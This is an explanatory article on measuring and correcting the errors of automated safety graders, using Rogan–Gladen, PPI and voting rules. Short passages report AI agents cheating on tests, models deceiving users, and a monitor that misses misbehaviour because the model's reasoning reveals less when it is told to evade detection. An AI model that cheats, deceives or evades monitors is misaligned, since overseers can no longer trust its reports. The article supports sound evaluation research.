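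An audit can misstate a grader's error rates if researchers drop ambiguous outputs, tune a threshold on the same outputs they use to report accuracy, or show the grader's verdict to the people who decide the reference label.

STARD 2015 is a checklist of 30 items that medical researchers should report when they evaluate a test, set out by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*. Most of the items on methods and results have a direct equivalent for graders:

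| STARD items | Equivalent in an audit of a grader |
|---|---|
| Selection of participants (6 to 9) | Which methods and requests the outputs came from, and how researchers sampled them |
| Details of the test and the reference standard (10) | The grader's exact version, prompt and settings, and the written labelling criteria |
| Cut-offs, and whether researchers set them in advance (12) | The grader's threshold, and the treatment of partial compliance |
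| Blinding (13) | Whether readers knew the method or the grader's verdict |
| Unclear and missing results (15 and 16) | Disputed verdicts, and outputs that the grader refused to label |
| Variation in accuracy (17) | Error rates for each method |
| Severity of disease and alternative diagnoses (21) | The mix of full and partial harm, and of refusals and other harmless outputs |
| Cross-tabulation and confidence intervals (23 and 24) | All four counts, with an interval for each error rate |

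A checklist can't fix a weak audit, and the first version of STARD, published in 2003, changed medical reporting only a little. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported an average of 1.4 more items after it came out. Even so, the cross-tabulation is easy to include. With all four counts, and the share of each group that people checked, readers can calculate the error rates and see in which direction the grader tends to err.

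## Can a small set of human labels correct the ranking?

If people label some of the outputs, researchers can estimate the grader's error rates and correct each method's score. But a correction that uses the same error rates for every method does not change their ranking. To change it, researchers need labels for outputs from each method, and when harm is rare, a few hundred labels may not be enough.

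### Working back from the flagged rate

The flagged rate equals the false positive rate plus J times the harm rate. Solving for the harm rate gives

**estimated harm rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ J**

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier example, the two defences have true harm rates of 6% and 2%, and the over-flagging grader has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 0.20. The grader flags 24.6% of the worse defence's outputs. Subtracting the false positive rate of 20 points leaves 4.6 points, and dividing by a J of 0.77 gives the true rate of 6%.

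If researchers wrongly put the false positive rate at 0.22, J becomes 0.75 and the estimate falls to 3.5%. The better defence has a flagged rate of 21.5%, so its estimate is −0.6%. Researchers often replace such impossible values with zero, as *SARS-CoV-2 epidemiological trend before vaccination era* did in an Italian antibody survey. But if several good defences all get zero, nobody can tell which is best.

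The estimated gap between the two defences barely changes, from 4 points to 4.1, because the mistaken false positive rate cancels when we subtract one estimate from the other. For the same reason, a shared correction can't fix a ranking. It subtracts one number from every flagged rate and divides every result by another, so whichever method scored higher before still scores higher. If the grader's error rates are the same for every method, a shared correction can recover the size of a difference or a ratio, but the order was already right on average.

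A dispute from the start of the covid pandemic shows how much can depend on the false positive rate. In 2020, researchers tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, they eventually estimated that 1.2% had been infected, or 2.8% after weighting the sample to match the county's population. A reanalysis put the test's false positive rate at 0.5%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 1.2%.

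These figures imply that about 1.5% of the tests were positive. If the specificity was 98.8%, false positives would make up 1.2 points of that 1.5%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be about 0.4%. If it was 99.8%, the estimate would be 1.6%. The reanalysis concluded that the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2.1%.

A Canadian survey had the same difficulty. Using samples from spring 2020, *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* estimated that 0.5% of people had antibodies if the test's specificity was 100%, but 0.08% if its specificity was 99.6% and its sensitivity slightly higher. Safety graders often have much higher false positive rates than either test.

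### How precise is the corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the graded outputs and the human labels. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is

[F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − H)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ m₀ + H² × S(1 − S) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here F is the flagged rate, H the estimated harm rate, FPR the false positive rate and S the sensitivity. The grader has labelled n outputs, and people have labelled m₀ outputs as harmless and m₁ as harmful. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side.

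Suppose the grader labels 1,000 outputs from the worse defence and people label another 200 chosen at random, of which 12 are harmful and 188 harmless. The interval is then 6% ± 7.8 points, so the correction barely narrows down the harm rate. Almost four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so even labelling an unlimited number of outputs with the grader would only narrow the interval to ± 7.0 points. Using the 200 human labels alone would give 6% ± 3.3 points.

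Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate beats the human labels alone, assuming unlimited grading. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the true rate must lie between 17% and 83% for the correction to help. By the same formula, both must reach about 95% for a harm rate of 6%, and about 98% for a harm rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven language models as graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

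They also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless outputs. In our terms, it is

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1 ÷ F − 1) × √(FPR ÷ miss rate)

Researchers first label a small pilot set, such as ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates, and then use the rule to divide the remaining labels. For the over-flagging grader, the rule gives about eight harmless outputs for each harmful one. With 200 labels, this split produces an interval of ± 8.0 points, compared with ± 10.2 for an even split. The random sample's interval is slightly narrower than both, because the rule assumes sensitivity and specificity close to 1, and this grader's specificity is only 0.80. A random sample is also easier to collect, since finding extra harmful outputs means reading many harmless ones.

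### Multiplying by precision

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend a simpler correction, which is to multiply the flagged rate by the grader's precision. With N outputs in total, the product is

(TP + FP) ÷ N × TP ÷ (TP + FP) = TP ÷ N = **sensitivity × harm rate**

Scaling by precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful cases a grader missed. In Gao's data, where the true harm rate was 45%, it lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true rate. But Phi-3.5-mini under-flags, and the correction lowers its rate from 36% to 29%, which makes it less accurate. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't help a grader with low recall.

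Researchers must measure precision separately for each method, because precision depends on the harm rate. The over-flagging grader has a precision of 23.6% on the worse defence and 9.0% on the better one. Multiplying each flagged rate by its own precision gives 5.8% and 1.9%, close to the true 6% and 2%. If researchers measured precision only on the worse defence and used it for both, they would get 5.8% and 5.1%, because multiplying every flagged rate by the same number leaves their order and ratios unchanged.

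Even with a separate precision figure for each method, the correction can rank two methods in the wrong order if the grader catches a much larger share of the safer method's harm. When the grader misses little, the correction uses human labels efficiently, because people read only flagged outputs, which contain nearly all the harm. With 200 such labels and 1,000 graded outputs, the interval for the worse defence is about ± 1.6 points, half as wide as the interval from 200 labels on randomly chosen outputs alone. The interval doesn't account for harm that the grader missed.

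### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the worse defence, it could work like this:

1. The grader labels 1,000 outputs and flags 24.6% of them.
2. People label another 200 outputs, chosen at random from the same defence, and find 14 harmful (7%).
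3. The grader labels those 200 as well and flags 54 (27%), which is 20 points more than people did.
4. Subtracting 20 points from 24.6% gives an estimate of 4.6%.

The human sample happened to contain a little more harm than the true 6%, and PPI overcompensated. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the two flagged rates:

**estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled set)**

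This is ordinary PPI when λ is 1 and the human rate alone when λ is 0. Researchers choose the λ that minimises the variance. For this grader and these sample sizes, that λ is about 0.2, so the estimate is 7% + 0.2 × (24.6% − 27%), or 6.5%. The grader flagged more of the labelled sample than of the large set, which suggests the sample contained more harm than usual. PPI++ therefore lowers the human rate slightly. The same labels would give a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 3.9%.

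Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. Their formulas give an interval for the worse defence of ± 7.8 points with Rogan–Gladen, ± 6.1 with PPI and ± 3.0 with PPI++. The human labels alone gave ± 3.3, so the grader's 1,000 labels add only about as much precision as 35 more human labels would.

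Rogan–Gladen performs so badly because it divides by J, which magnifies chance errors when J is small. In PPI++, λ approaches zero as J does, so a useless grader gets almost no weight and the estimate approaches the rate from the human labels alone.

The differences were just as large on real data. Chen and colleagues used human votes between three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated 10% of them as the labelled sample. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 graded the answers. The average 90% interval for a win rate was 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100, with Rogan–Gladen, compared with 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

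Rogan–Gladen has one advantage, which Lee and colleagues emphasise. It works even when the harm rate in the labelled outputs differs from the rate in the outputs being scored, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI needs the grader's average error to be the same in both, and that error changes with the harm rate. For example, the over-flagging grader overstates harm by 18.6 points when the true rate is 6% but by only 9.7 points when it is 45%. If researchers took the correction from a test set that was 45% harmful, PPI would estimate the worse defence's harm rate at about 15% instead of the true 6%.

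Rogan–Gladen is therefore better suited to old test sets with unusual harm rates. If researchers can label a random sample of each method's own outputs, both estimators are valid and PPI++ is more precise.

### Reusing one model's error rates for another

Labelling every method separately is expensive, so researchers would like to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. *Beyond Consensus* tested a correction of this kind on feedback that language models had written about students' faulty Python programs. The fourteen language models used as graders typically accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. If we treat invalid feedback as harm, the first figure is their specificity and the second is their sensitivity, so these graders under-flag harm.

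Voting helped a little. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 graders objected caught 31% of the invalid items, compared with 19% for a majority vote. But more than a quarter of the invalid items drew no objection from any grader, so no voting rule could catch them.

The researchers then fitted the flagged-rate equation to all 196 pairs of grader and feedback writer at once. They estimated the 14 true rates and 28 grader error rates that best explained the labels, while keeping the results close to human labels for some of the writers. Without human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. With human labels for five writers, the error on a sixth averaged 1.2 points, compared with a maximum error of 2.8 points for the best voting rule. The paper calls the 1.2 points a maximum error, but each of the six tests predicted only one writer, so the figure is an average of six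 individual errors.

This method assumes that each grader has the same error rates on every writer's feedback. The results suggest that this assumption was close enough to true to estimate each writer's share of invalid items well, but not necessarily to rank the writers. Of the six writers whose feedback people had labelled, four had shares between 6.5% and 7.2%, so an error of 1.2 percentage points could put those four in almost any order.

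Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when the assumption fails. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels.

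Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the graders' errors and the rest to compare the models. On the 717 biology questions, the results for Gemma 3's lead in accuracy over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Estimate | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
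| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen 2.5's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with as many labels as the shared correction | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++ with twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the shared correction put it far behind, with an interval that excluded the true value. The graders' error rates differed greatly between the two models. Mistral Large wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. If we treat a wrong answer as harm, these are false positive rates.

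The uncorrected labels already had the models in the wrong order, so the shared correction did not cause the reversal. It widened the false gap from 12.7 points to 33 by dividing it by Qwen 2.5's J of 0.38. Someone who saw only the corrected result would have had more reason to believe the wrong ranking.

Fiedler derives a formula for the error that comes from using method B's error rates to correct method A. In terms of harm, the correction overstates A's harm rate by

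**[harm_A × (sensitivity_A − sensitivity_B) + (1 − harm_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)] ÷ J_B**

When harm is rare, almost all of this error comes from the difference in false positive rates. If the over-flagging grader's false positive rate were two points higher on A than on B, the correction would overstate A's harm rate by about 2.5 points, which is enough to reverse the order of many good defences.

Labels from one model can't correct another through PPI++ either. Fiedler proves that if we use another model's labels in PPI++ and assume equal errors, the λ that removes the bias is 1 ÷ J, which makes the estimator identical to Rogan–Gladen.

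Separate labels solved only part of the problem in biology. Rogan–Gladen's intervals became too wide to be useful, while PPI++ got the order right but exaggerated Gemma 3's lead. PPI++ gives a weak grader little weight, so it probably exaggerated the lead because the lead happened to be larger on the labelled questions than on the others. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, and another split might have given better or worse results.

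Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each model, and the difference between them, before they use the same error rates for both models. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (interval 3.0 to 15.6) with Mistral Large as the grader. PPI++ put it behind by 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

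### Limiting the error rates to a plausible range

With few human labels, an estimate of the grader's error rates can be far from the truth by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce this problem by limiting the estimates to plausible ranges. They use the human labels to calculate one range for the grader's sensitivity and another for its false positive rate. They then look for the harm rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the human and automatic labels.

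In one test, Llama 3.3 70B graded responses from Alpaca-7B, an older model, and the researchers estimated the share that was unsafe. The limits reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the strongest existing methods. Grouping the responses by the grader's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced it by over 30% when labels were scarce. A 9% cut in squared error makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, and a 30% cut makes it about 16% smaller.

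The estimates also become slightly biased if the true error rates lie outside the limits. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which researchers set each error rate to a single value. If those values are wrong, collecting more data reduces the random error but not the bias. By their formula, when the harm rate is 6%, a mistake in the false positive rate has about 16 times the effect of an equal mistake in sensitivity.

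Limits taken from a different method's outputs could therefore recreate the problem Fiedler found. Shen and colleagues took their limits from the same model's outputs, but they estimated one model's failure rate at a time and did not test whether the limits improve a ranking.

### When correction makes the ranking worse

Correcting each method separately removes the distortion from unequal errors, but it adds random error from the human labels. If the grader's errors were already nearly equal across methods, the correction can make the ranking worse.

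The table uses the two defences with harm rates of 6% and 2% to show how large this effect can be. The over-flagging grader has the same error rates on both. It labels 1,000 outputs per defence, and people label 200 more. In the last row, people instead label 200 of the flagged outputs. The figures come from Chen and colleagues' formulas and standard approximations.

| Score used to rank the defences | Measured gap in points, with 95% interval | Chance of the wrong order |
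|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | 3.1 ± 3.7 | 5% |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 4.0 ± 4.8 | 5% |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 4.0 ± 11.1 | 24% |
| PPI | 4.0 ± 8.6 | 18% |
| Human labels alone | 4.0 ± 3.8 | 2% |
| PPI++ | 4.0 ± 3.6 | 1% |
| Flagged rate × precision | 3.9 ± 1.8 | Below 0.1% |

Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections remove the bias in the size of the gap, but they make the wrong order almost five times as likely. Ordinary PPI gets the order wrong nearly as often. Scaling by precision does best because this grader misses only 3% of the harm. It would work poorly for a grader that missed most of the harm from one defence and little from the other.

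Lee and colleagues saw both outcomes when they ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers. They repeated the test with 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the human votes to correct the grader. The table shows how often the full ranking matched the human one:

| Grader | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
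| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of the votes used for correction | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped with the two graders that usually got the order wrong. GPT-4.1 usually got the order right without it, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. With four times as many labels, the correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking too. Even where the correction helped, the ranking was still wrong in at least a quarter of the splits, although the closest two chatbots had win rates almost six points apart.

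When unequal grader errors have reversed the order of two defences, it is worth collecting human labels for each defence separately. In an earlier example, a grader that caught all harm put two defences in the wrong order because its false positive rate was 5% on the worse one and 10% on the better one. With 200 random labels per defence, PPI++ would restore the correct order more than 99% of the time. Multiplying each defence's score by the grader's precision on that defence would also restore it, because this grader misses no harm.

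None of these corrections can make up for having almost no harmful outputs in the sample. If the two harm rates were 0.6% and 0.2%, a random sample of 200 outputs from each defence would contain about one harmful output from the worse defence and, two times in three, none from the better one. PPI++ would then have very few harmful examples to base its correction on. Labelling only flagged outputs would find more of the harmful ones, but 1,000 graded outputs from each defence would still contain only about six harmful ones from the worse defence and two from the better one.

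## How should methods be compared when the grader leans one way?

A team can't remove its grader's errors, but it can plan a comparison so that they are less likely to decide the result. Planning starts with the grader's threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how common harm is. The table shows one grader at four thresholds. The top row shows the over-flagging grader from earlier examples. The other rows assume that its scores for harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width. The last two columns give the number of outputs per method needed to detect a 4-point gap with 80% power.

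| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Harm rates of 2% and 6% | Harm rates of 30% and 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.20 | 2,900 | 4,100 |
| 0.86 | 0.05 | 1,100 | 3,200 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 820 | 4,000 |
| 0.44 | 0.002 | 980 | 6,200 |

False alarms matter most when harm is rare, so the most efficient of these thresholds in that case misses about a third of the harm. A lower threshold works best when harm is common.

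High specificity also limits how much false positive rates can differ between methods. Suppose two defences have harm rates of 2% and 6%, and the grader's false positive rate is a fifth higher on the safer one. At the lowest threshold, the false positive rates would be 24% for the safer defence and 20% for the other, enough to reverse their order. With rates of 1.2% and 1%, the order would stay correct. However, a high threshold lets miss rates differ more, which is a concern if one method changes the style of harmful answers.

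A team searching for any failure needs high sensitivity instead. If one of 1,000 outputs is harmful, the lowest threshold has a 97% chance of catching it but also raises about 200 false alarms. The threshold with 0.65 sensitivity raises only about ten false alarms but has a 35% chance of missing the harmful output.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) chose high sensitivity when it searched transcripts of AI agents' test runs for cheating. It used language models as reviewers and found it useful to start with "overzealous" ones, for example by telling them to flag any internet search. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible, but people checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Without that check, the number of flags from such a search would be a poor score for ranking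 models.

Teams should fix the threshold before they grade the methods they are comparing, and use the same one for every method. A threshold chosen for one grader may not suit another. Apollo Research, which tests monitors for AI coding agents, measures separately whether a monitor ranks cases correctly and whether its scores are accurate in absolute terms. Finding the 50 worst cases requires only a correct ranking, but a rule that sends every case scoring above 8 to review depends on the absolute scores.

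### Adding a second check

A second grader can remove many false alarms by rereading only what the first one flagged. Suppose the over-flagging grader comes first, and an output counts as harmful only if a second grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 agrees. If their errors are independent, the pair has

sensitivity = 0.97 × 0.90 = **0.87**

false positive rate = 0.20 × 0.05 = **0.01**

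With harm rates of 2% and 6%, the pair of graders needs about 560 outputs per method instead of 2,900, and the second grader scores at most a quarter of them.

Shared errors reduce this benefit. If f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the graders' false alarms, the pair's false positive rate is

f₁ × f₂ + ρ × √[f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)]

Running the same grader twice is the worst case because it tends to repeat its errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had language models judge the same pairs of answers several times. A model's errors on repeated attempts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If the over-flagging grader checked its own flags and its errors were independent, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to 4%. The rate would fall only to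 about 15% with the MiniMax correlations and about 19% with the Qwen3 correlations.

Different models also make some of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. With the second grader from the example, those correlations would give false positive rates of 4.7% and 1.6%. These figures are rough illustrations, because both studies measured errors in choosing the better of two answers rather than false alarms about harm.

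So pairing a leading model with a small open one can help if the small one is accurate enough. In the same study, a vote by 11 leading and open models was right on 71% of safety comparisons, compared with 68% for a vote by GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a general benchmark, where the leading models were far more accurate than the open ones, the three-model vote did slightly better (93.3% against 91.5%).

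Even a second grader with a correlation of 0.42 would cut the number of outputs needed to about 1,000 per method. However, the remaining false alarms are outputs that both graders wrongly flag. If one method produces most of these outputs, the pair can still rank the methods wrongly.

### Majority votes and vetoes

When several graders read every output, the voting rule matters as much as the number of graders. The table gives sensitivity and false positive rate for three graders with independent errors:

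| Rule for calling an output harmful | Three under-flagging graders | Three over-flagging graders |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 0.40, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.20 |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.78, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.49 |
| At least two flag it | 0.35, 0.0003 | 1.00, 0.10 |
| All three flag it | 0.06, almost 0 | 0.91, 0.01 |

Majority voting makes the under-flagging graders miss more harm than each does alone, because two of them rarely catch the same harmful output. They do better if an output counts as harmful when any one of them flags it. Over-flagging graders need the opposite rule, which counts an output as harmful only when all of them flag it.

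In *Beyond Consensus*, letting any four of the 14 graders veto an item caught more bad feedback than a majority vote and cut the largest error in a model's estimated failure rate from 4.8 points to 2.8. The veto was also less sensitive to missing data. About 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule treated each one as an objection, so its largest error was 14.8 points until the researchers repaired the data. The researchers still needed human labels to find that four was the best number for the veto.

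A large panel of graders provides less information than its size suggests when the graders' errors are correlated. If k graders have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent graders. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders. Adding more combinations with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.8. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a new family adds more independent information than a new prompt.

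That panel still did better than any of its members, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. The largest gap was on one dataset, where the judge scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%. A panel won't reliably beat its best member, so testing both on the same human labels is worthwhile.

Researchers should also treat each output, rather than each grader's vote, as one observation when they test for statistical significance. If ten graders read 100 outputs, there are 100 observations. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of their test comparisons became significant only for that reason.

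### Dividing the human labels

Annotating the outputs of five models for *Beyond Consensus* took an estimated 200 person-hours. The published counts come to about 5,000 items, so each took nearly two and a half minutes on average. At that pace, labeling 400 items would take about 16 hours.

Suppose a team has 400 labels for two defences with harm rates of 2% and 6%, and the over-flagging grader has already read 1,000 outputs from each. The team can label flagged and unflagged outputs separately and combine the results:

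**estimated harm rate = F × p + (1 − F) × m**

Here F is the flagged rate, and p and m are again the harmful shares of the labelled flagged and unflagged outputs. In theory, the most precise split of labels between the flagged and unflagged groups is in proportion to F√[p(1 − p)] and (1 − F)√[m(1 − m)]. For both defences, that means about three quarters of the labels go to flagged outputs.

| How the team uses 400 labels | Estimated gap in points, with 95% interval |
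|---|---|
| 200 random outputs per defence, ignoring the grader | 4.0 ± 3.8 |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged per defence | 4.0 ± 2.6 |
| 148 flagged and 52 unflagged per defence | 4.0 ± 2.4 |
| Best split between the defences as well | 4.0 ± 2.3 |

The even split in the second row is better in practice, even though its interval is slightly wider. The intervals assume that the team knows how rare misses are, but a sample of 52 unflagged outputs from the worse defence would usually contain no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of unflagged outputs could still be harmful. The missed harm could then be as much as 4.3 points, which is larger than the gap. With 100 unflagged outputs and no harm found, the limit on missed harm falls to about 2.3 points.

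The labels should be split differently when the grader under-flags. If its sensitivity is 0.40 and its false positive rate is 0.01, more than nine tenths of the labels for the worse defence should go to unflagged outputs, which include most of the harmful ones.

Dividing the labels equally between the defences loses almost nothing, as the last two rows show. With many methods, a team can label a small batch from each, then use the remaining labels on methods whose order is still in doubt. It should choose outputs at random within each group in both rounds.

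### How large an error would explain the gap?

A tipping-point analysis asks how unequal the grader's errors would have to be for the measured gap to disappear. Suppose a grader flags 14% of method A's outputs and 19% of method B's. If its sensitivity is 0.95 on both and both have a true harm rate of 10%, real harm contributes 9.5 points to each score. False alarms must account for the rest:

- **Method A:** (14 − 9.5) ÷ 0.9 = a false positive rate of 5.0%
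- **Method B:** (19 − 9.5) ÷ 0.9 = a false positive rate of 10.6%

A difference of 5.6 points in false positive rates would therefore explain the whole gap. When the sensitivities are equal, this difference is the measured gap divided by one minus the shared harm rate. It hardly depends on the guess of 10% for that rate, since any shared harm rate that fits the scores gives a difference between 5.0 and 5.9 points.

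The team then checks whether its audit rules out a difference that large. If people label 100 harmless outputs from each method and find five false positives in each group, the methods' actual false positive rates could still differ by nearly 7 points, so the ranking could still be wrong. With 200 outputs per method and ten false positives in each group, the largest plausible difference is about 4.6 points, which is below the tipping point.

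Sampling error in the flagged rates makes the test harder to pass. If the grader read 1,000 outputs per method, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be as small as 1.8 points. A 2-point difference in false positive rates would then be enough to explain it. Unequal miss rates are less of a concern in this example, because the grader's sensitivity would have to be 50 points lower on A than on B to produce the gap.

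A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why both kinds of error need checking. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with two models and used a monitor to flag seriously misaligned actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor raised 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About seven more false alarms per 10,000 harmless tasks for Sol than for Astra would explain that gap. Ruling out so small a difference by auditing harmless tasks would take thousands of labels, but people could read all 107 flagged tasks instead.

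Reading the flagged cases would not reveal misbehaviour that the monitor missed. If the monitor were less than half as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's, Astra could be just as misaligned as Sol and still get 34 flags. OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the models' written reasoning, and the card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about its misbehaviour. Much of the evidence on evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so the drop in sensitivity on ordinary coding tasks may be much smaller. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the monitor's recall on known misbehaviour by each model.

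### One scanner, two sets of graders

The choice of grader can change results even in widely used tools. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack on a language model and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and graded the roughly 23,000 responses twice, once with Garak's own graders, most of which are fixed rules, and once with Grok 4.1, a general language model.

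Garak's graders and Grok gave different verdicts on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another. To estimate which was more accurate, the researchers compared both with labels from another language model, GPT-5.2. Garak's graders matched those labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. Garak's rules did better in four categories, so replacing every rule would have made some results worse.

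These accuracy figures may favour Grok, since two language models can share mistakes. On 200 responses that one of the researchers labelled, GPT-5.2 raised ten false alarms and missed four successful attacks. The study measured disagreement about single responses, which doesn't show how often the ranking of the three models would change.

Erez and colleagues suggest showing the uncertainty in each success rate as plus or minus the grader's error rate. For some attacks, this gives ranges as wide as ±33 points. But a success rate can be off by that much only if every error runs in the same direction. Reporting false alarms and misses separately would give a narrower range and show which way the success rate is likely to be wrong.

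### What to report

For a ranking, the most important items on the adapted STARD checklist are the grader's exact version and the four counts, given separately for each method. Reports should also include how often the grader used each label. They should state the rule for handling missing verdicts, since *Beyond Consensus* shows how much these can distort a vote. For a panel, Yang, Hou and Yang recommend reporting the correlation between the graders' errors as well as the number of graders.

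Reporting the ranking under a second grader as well, ideally one of a different kind, takes little extra work. If the order changes, the ranking depends on the grader. If it stays the same, the result is more credible, though both graders could share an error.

Some developers publish part of this information. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from its older model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. The card gives only one precision figure (81%) and one recall figure (84%) for the monitor, both measured on a separate set of conversations.

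Those figures are enough for a rough tipping-point analysis. If 81% of the flags on the newer model were right, the monitor correctly caught deception in 1.7% of its responses. If the monitor's recall was the same for both models, o3 would be no more deceptive than the newer model only if at most 35% of the flags on o3 were right. Such a large difference in precision seems unlikely, and people could test for it by reading 100 flagged responses from each model.

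The RAND research institute has also reported average errors of between 9 and 25 percentage points for its automatic graders of open-ended answers. The best grader did about as well as a small group of non-experts. These averages leave out the direction of each error, so they don't show whether a grader tends to score too high or too low.

Nobody seems to have counted how many system cards give error rates for their graders, but related evidence suggests that detailed reporting is uneven. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers state whether they compared an automatic grader with people or another grader, how often the two agreed, and whether the check covered all the test items. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to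 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No test in these reports even partly met more than 11 of the roughly 20 criteria that applied. All three reports predate the standard, and the researchers chose them because they were relatively detailed.

EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a wider database of published benchmark results, shows similar gaps. In it, 78% of the results leave out at least one detail of the set-up, most often the limit on output length, which can affect a safety grader's verdicts. The Astra card is long, but two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that it gave "barely any details" about one internal test of factual errors, including how many items the test had.

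OpenAI rescores older models for each new system card. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its graders and policies change. Comparing models within one card therefore avoids the problem that changed the order of models in HELM.

### When the extra work is worth it

Better automatic grading is often cheap. A full Garak scan cost roughly $15 before upgrades. Replacing the few rules where it helped most added $0.15 and raised measured accuracy from 72% to 82%, and further replacements brought it to 89% for $1.66. Replacing all the rules cost $5.25 and improved accuracy by less than one more point. The real gains may be a little smaller, because the researchers used the same responses to choose which rules to replace and to measure accuracy.

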